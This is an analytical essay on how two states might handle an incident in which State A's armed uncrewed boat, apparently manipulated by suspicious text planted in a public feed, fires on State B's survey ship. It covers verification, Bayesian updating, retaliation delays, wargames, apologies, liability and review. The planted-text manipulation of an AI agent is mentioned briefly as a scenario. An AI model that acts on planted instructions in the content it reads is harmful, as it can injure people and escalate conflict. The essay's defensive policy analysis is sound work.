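State B's next step is to protect its forces. The survey ship should move away from the five boats if it still can. Other ships can raise their alert level, but they shouldn't aim weapons radars at the boats unless a boat threatens them. State B should also announce its movements, for instance "a rescue helicopter will reach our survey ship at 02:58". State A's crewed ships might otherwise mistake the helicopter for the start of an attack.

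### Set questions and checks

While Captain Dahl is on the telephone, State B's officer asks him questions from a list that both sides already have:

- Which of your other systems run the same software or read the same information?
- Who can fire the boats' guns now?
- How do you know that the boats have stopped?
- What should we see in the next half hour?
- Which part of your notice are you least sure of?

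If State B had asked at 02:50 what the six boats in square K9 read, State A's operators might have stopped them before 03:05, even without knowing about the suspicious text.

The list leaves out "Why did it fire?" and "Who is behind this?" because Captain Dahl can't know the answers yet, and State B might later treat his guess as State A's official position.

The officer then compares the answers with State B's own radar and radio recordings. Before he looks at the recordings, he should write down what he expects them to show if the notice is true and if it is false. Otherwise, a tired officer can read almost any movement as confirmation if he hopes for peace, or as a threat if he expects war.

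A minister should also ask State B's intelligence services whether they planted anything in State A's feeds. The duty officer probably won't know, and he should follow the same procedure either way.

### Updating the estimate with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is a formula for changing a probability when new evidence arrives. It is easiest to follow by counting cases. All the numbers here are invented.

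State B initially puts the probability of a deliberate attack at 50%, so out of 1,000 incidents like this one, it would expect 500 deliberate attacks and 500 cases of manipulation. The owner sends a message in 90% of the manipulation cases (450) and 60% of the deliberate ones (300). Of the 750 incidents with a message, 300 are deliberate, so receiving a message lowers the probability of a deliberate attack to 40%.

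In the earlier example, guilty states would send a bare excuse almost as often as innocent ones, so the excuse lowered suspicion by only one percentage point. A notice like State A's contains positions and predictions that State B can check, which should make a guilty state less willing to send one.

Suppose the owner then stands down in 80% of the manipulation cases that had a message and in 10% of the deliberate ones. The cases where the owner stands down then include 360 manipulations and 30 deliberate attacks, so the probability that the attack was deliberate is now 30 out of 390, or about 8%.

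If State A promises to withdraw the boats but they stay where they are, State B should become more suspicious. Of the incidents with a message but no stand-down, 270 are deliberate attacks and 90 result from manipulation, so the probability of a deliberate attack is 75%.

Once it is known that a stand-down reassures victims, a government planning an attack can include one. The table shows how the 8% changes as more attackers do this.

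| Deliberate attackers who stand down | Probability of a deliberate attack after a stand-down |
|---|---|
| 10% | 8% |
| 30% | 20% |
| 60% | 33% |
| 80% | 40% |

In the last row, guilty and innocent states stand down equally often, so State B learns nothing from the stand-down and the estimate stays at 40%. State B can make it harder for a guilty state to imitate an innocent one by asking State A to keep its boats away until the survey is finished, however long that takes.

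The result also depends on the starting estimate. If State B had been 90% sure of a deliberate attack, perhaps because it already expected a war, the same message and stand-down would lower its estimate only to about 43%.

The calculation also leaves out malfunctions. An owner whose boat malfunctioned would probably send the same message and withdraw as readily. If State B splits the 500 innocent cases equally between manipulation and malfunction, each has a probability of about 46%. The evidence makes a deliberate attack unlikely, but it gives no reason to believe an outsider was involved.

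### How long to hold fire

A captain defending his ship may have only seconds to shoot at a boat that is aiming at him, and a notification should never take away his right to do so. Retaliation can usually wait for days, because State B can still sink a boat or impose sanctions next week.

Suppose wrongly retaliating against an innocent State A would do four times as much harm as wrongly holding back against a guilty one. Retaliation does less expected harm than waiting only if the probability of a deliberate attack is above 80%. At 40% or 8%, State B should clearly wait. Even at 75%, after a broken promise to withdraw, it should wait a little longer. Moving the survey ship out of range makes waiting safer, which raises the threshold.

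State B shouldn't promise to wait indefinitely, though. It can hold back in stages and extend the pause only when State A has done what it said it would:

| State B holds back until | It extends the pause if |
|---|---|
| 02:50 | Captain Dahl confirms the notice by telephone |
| 03:05 | the five boats have turned south-west |
| 04:00 | they are still leaving and no other boat is approaching |
| 08:00 | notice 2 has arrived and agrees with State B's radar |

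State B can adopt most of this procedure without State A's agreement. A wargame run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution supports doing so. It was set in the South China Sea six years in the future, with large numbers of uncrewed craft on both sides. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* reports that the experts who played it thought the United States should adopt safety rules for such craft even if China ignored them. Shugart, who convened the game, argued that the United States would give up little by adopting the rules because it would probably program its craft that way anyway. This is expert opinion, and the game did not compare groups with and without the rules.

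### Wargames about accidents and drones

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, ran the wargame closest to State A's situation. They divided 214 people with military, intelligence, government or academic backgrounds into 48 teams, which advised the American president in a crisis near the Taiwan Strait. Each team first recommended rules for using a new AI weapon. The researchers randomly varied the weapon's accuracy and its crew's level of training. The president then used the weapon regardless of the team's recommendations, and it misfired, causing casualties among China's maritime militia. The teams learned that it had not worked as intended and then chose a response.

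The weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no significant effect on the recommendations. After the misfire, the teams' choices depended on whether China seemed to want to escalate or preserve the status quo. Teams that had chosen aggressive actions before the accident had a 94% chance of doing so again afterwards, compared with 65% for those that had chosen calming ones. These figures are rough because there were only 48 teams, and the 65% could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 78%.

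The players were on the side that owned the weapon, so the game can't show whether a victim would believe the explanation. It does suggest that State B's behaviour after the shot will affect what State A does next. State B therefore has a reason to look calm even while it is still suspicious.

Lamparth and colleagues also had three OpenAI models play the same game. Describing the simulated players as strict pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the models' choices. The newest of the three was GPT-4o, so this is weak evidence about current models. Still, before relying on any AI adviser in a crisis, State B would want to test whether its advice changes with such descriptions.

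Other wargames have examined how states respond when they lose a drone. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) gave national security professionals crises in which either a drone or a crewed aircraft was shot down, and checked the results with a survey experiment. He wrote in War on the Rocks that the groups played almost identical games at the same time, and that using drones could lead to less escalation. In MIT SHASS's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, he explains that a state is less likely to retaliate when it has lost "a machine but not a man or woman on board".

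In the boat 3 incident, by contrast, an uncrewed boat fired on people, so Lin-Greenberg's finding is little guide to how angry State B will be. But it suggests that State A might tolerate the loss of a patrol boat if State B had to sink one in self-defence. State B should take more care around the crewed ships that State A sends to replace the boats.

Those crewed ships may also send an unintended signal. Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more* (2019) reports that some of Lin-Greenberg's players preferred a crewed bomber to an uncrewed one because it showed "skin in the game". State B could take a crewed ship as a sign that State A is more determined to control the area, so State A should explain why it is sending one. Military Times also notes that Chinese or Russian officers might not respond as these players did.

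### What apologies achieve

An apology can improve a state's image with a foreign public. *Apology Diplomacy* reports survey experiments in which some respondents read that Russia had apologised for invading Ukraine, which could improve their view of Russia. However, Russia's invasion was deliberate, whereas State A would be apologising for something it says it did not intend.

The two sides may judge the same apology differently. *Interstate Conciliation in the Shadow of Deep Historical Grievances* (2026) tested how the public in Japan and China responded to Japanese apologies for war atrocities. Direct apologies had significant positive effects, but Japanese respondents thought them more sincere than Chinese respondents did. Japanese respondents also underestimated how willing the Chinese were to make peace. State A's minister may therefore overestimate how convincing his apology is and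 give up too soon when State B responds coldly.

Kitagawa and Chu observe in *The Impact of Political Apologies on Public Opinion* that apologies to foreign publics seem to provoke a domestic backlash. State A's government might face a strong backlash if its public believes that State A was itself tricked.

Research on individuals suggests that an apology should cost the person making it something. Szanton et al. (2025) recount that people find costly apologies more sincere, while an apology that came with an unfair offer in an economic game could provoke retaliation. Ohtsubo and Higuchi examined unintentional harm in *Apology Cost Is More Strongly Associated With Perceived Sincerity Than Forgiveness*. As the title indicates, the cost does more to make an apology believable than to make the victim forgive. States aren't individuals, but a minister who expresses regret for a shot and refuses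 to pay for the damage should probably expect a similar reaction.

None of these experiments asked people to judge a claim that an outsider had manipulated an AI system. Lamparth and colleagues' players knew the misfire was unintended, and the surveys about apologies concerned wars that governments had chosen to fight. Two related surveys did not ask this either. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) presented the British public with a Russian threat to launch nuclear weapons automatically, and *Algorithmic Aversion?* examined whether worries about accidents and responsibility affect attitudes to autonomous weapons. Any estimate of how often State B would believe State A is therefore still a guess.

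An experiment could give every team the same shot and the same damage but vary the explanation: malfunction, manipulation by an unknown party, or manipulation by the team's own country. It could also vary whether the boats withdraw. The results would replace some of the invented numbers in the Bayes example with measured ones.

### False notices and repeated excuses

A hostile State A could send notice 1 to buy time. While State B held its fire, State A could bring up more ships or let the five boats leave and attack from another direction. The staged pause limits this danger because it ends as soon as State A's forces do something the notice did not predict. State B should also keep watching the areas the notice doesn't mention.

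Research on rebel groups offers some evidence about when attackers say they made a mistake. Matesan's *Why Do Rebel Groups Apologize?* found that the odds of a group admitting a mistake rose by almost 27% with each additional death. At that rate, five more deaths would more than triple the odds. Deadlier attacks may have been mistakes more often, or groups may have wanted an excuse most when an attack hurt their reputation. If governments behave similarly, State B should expect an explanation after a serious attack, whether or not the explanation is true.

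Repeated incidents are easier to judge than a single claim. Suppose State B initially thinks there is a 10% chance that State A stages such incidents. The chance of three incidents in one year is 2% if State A is honest and 20% if it stages them. After the third incident that year, State B should raise its estimate to about 53%. But State A might instead be honest and careless, and State B's sailors would be in danger either way.

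Fear of a damaged reputation might discourage false notices, but nobody should rely on it. The political scientist Makito Takei notes that there is still little evidence on whether, and when, breaking a promise of peace damages a state's reputation. State B therefore needs a remedy that works even if other countries soon forget the false notice.

### The owner stays responsible

The parties can agree that the owner of an AI agent pays for the damage it does, whatever the cause. The owner then saves no money by convincing the others that an adversary caused the action.

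Suppose driving away the survey ship is worth 30 units to a guilty State A, and repairing the ship costs 40. If State B believes the excuse half the time, and drops its claim whenever it does, State A expects to pay 20 and comes out 10 ahead. If State A always has to pay, it loses 10.

The rule also gives an honest owner a reason to protect its agents. State A decided to arm a boat that reads a public feed, and only State A can disconnect the boat from that feed.

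An innocent State A would then be paying for somebody else's attack, and the adversary might even plant the text to make it pay. State A could later claim the money from whoever planted the text, but it may never find out who that was. This is unfair to State A, but making the crew of the survey ship pay would be more unfair.

A more serious problem arises when the victim doesn't know whose agent attacked it. In that case, the rule gives the owner more reason to stay silent, because it would have to pay more if it confessed. The two states could reduce this temptation by charging double to an owner that knew and kept quiet, though some owners would still take the chance of not being caught.

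A state's responsibility for damage shouldn't be grounds for retaliation. State B can demand repairs, better safeguards and an explanation, but if the attack was unintended, sinking State A's boats in response would be a new attack.

The rule also makes it less important to decide what kind of incident this was, because State A pays in either case. Sisson told VOA that AI incidents could be divided into accidents during research and deliberate attacks. An adversary-induced action is an accident for the owner and a deliberate attack by somebody else, so each government could argue for the category that suits it.

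The understanding between Trump and Xi on human control supports the same conclusion, since a state that keeps people in charge of military decisions can't plausibly blame the AI alone. But TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments would have to write the rule on payment separately from that understanding.

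### Corrections and the technical review

In the first days, both states should keep a shared list of every factual claim in the notices and mark each one "confirmed", "corrected" or "still unknown". State B also needs to correct its own statements. If its defence minister first told reporters that all eleven boats had attacked, he should say publicly that only one fired.

India's refusal to hold a joint inquiry after its 2022 missile launch shows why the two states should agree on the form of a review before they need one. A joint team is the natural choice if both sides can tolerate it. Otherwise the neutral experts who checked the first evidence can continue. Their first report, due within two weeks, should answer a short list of questions:

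- What did boat 3 read and do in the hour before the shot?
- Would it have fired without the suspicious text?
- Why did State A's safeguards fail to stop it?
- When did each message reach the people who needed it?

The last question applies to both states. If notice 1 took 25 minutes to reach State B's nearest captain, State B also has something to fix, which may make the review feel less like a trial of State A.

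As with the channel, the experts reviewing the incident should leave accusations to diplomats. They should also be allowed to write "we could not determine the cause", because if they have to name a cause, they will sometimes name the wrong one.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) sets out seven choices in designing an AI incident reporting system, and several apply here. One is whether people can report anonymously. An operator who noticed odd behaviour a week earlier may say so only if his admiral won't learn his name. Another is whether to include events that could have caused harm but didn't. The six boats in square K9 read the same text as boat 3 but never fired, and knowing why could help engineers work out why boat 3 fired.

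### Payment without admitting fault

State A should offer to repair the survey ship and treat its crew within the first week, just as Israel in 1967 offered compensation before Washington had accepted its explanation. The agreement should specify that the payment is not an admission about who caused the shot, so that State A's lawyers can approve it quickly and State B remains free to dispute the cause.

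Militaries sometimes make small condolence payments, known as solatia, to civilians they have lawfully harmed. *Service Members' Reactions to Amends for Lawful Civilian Casualties* surveyed service members about such cases. Most did not think the lawfulness of the harm justified offering nothing. They supported apologies and a review of policy, but tended to find typical solatia payments too small. The respondents were on the side that did the harm, and victims may well want more. State A should therefore cover the full cost of the damage and promise to change how it runs its boats, because a token sum could look like an insult.

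### Changing the channel afterwards

Each incident will expose faults in the channel. Here, the first message had no field for "other systems that read the same information", which let State A overlook the six boats. The two states should add that field, and they might also agree on a shorter time for passing a notice to captains at sea.

Yearly naval reviews would be too slow for such changes, but the American and Chinese navies now meet more often. According to Global Times, the two navies held maritime safety meetings in Hawaii in May 2026 and in Shanghai in November, and reviewed how both sides had followed the rules for encounters at sea and in the air. They could add uncrewed boats to the agenda.

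Godek and Elmgren would include officials with technical knowledge, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry in their proposed US-China dialogue. Company engineers may be the only people who can fix the model, but they also have a commercial reason to blame the feed or the operators. They should explain and repair the agent but not vote on the review's findings.

Before the patrols resume, the two duty offices should replay the night's events with their roles reversed. State B's officer would write the first message, and Captain Dahl would have to decide whether to believe it.
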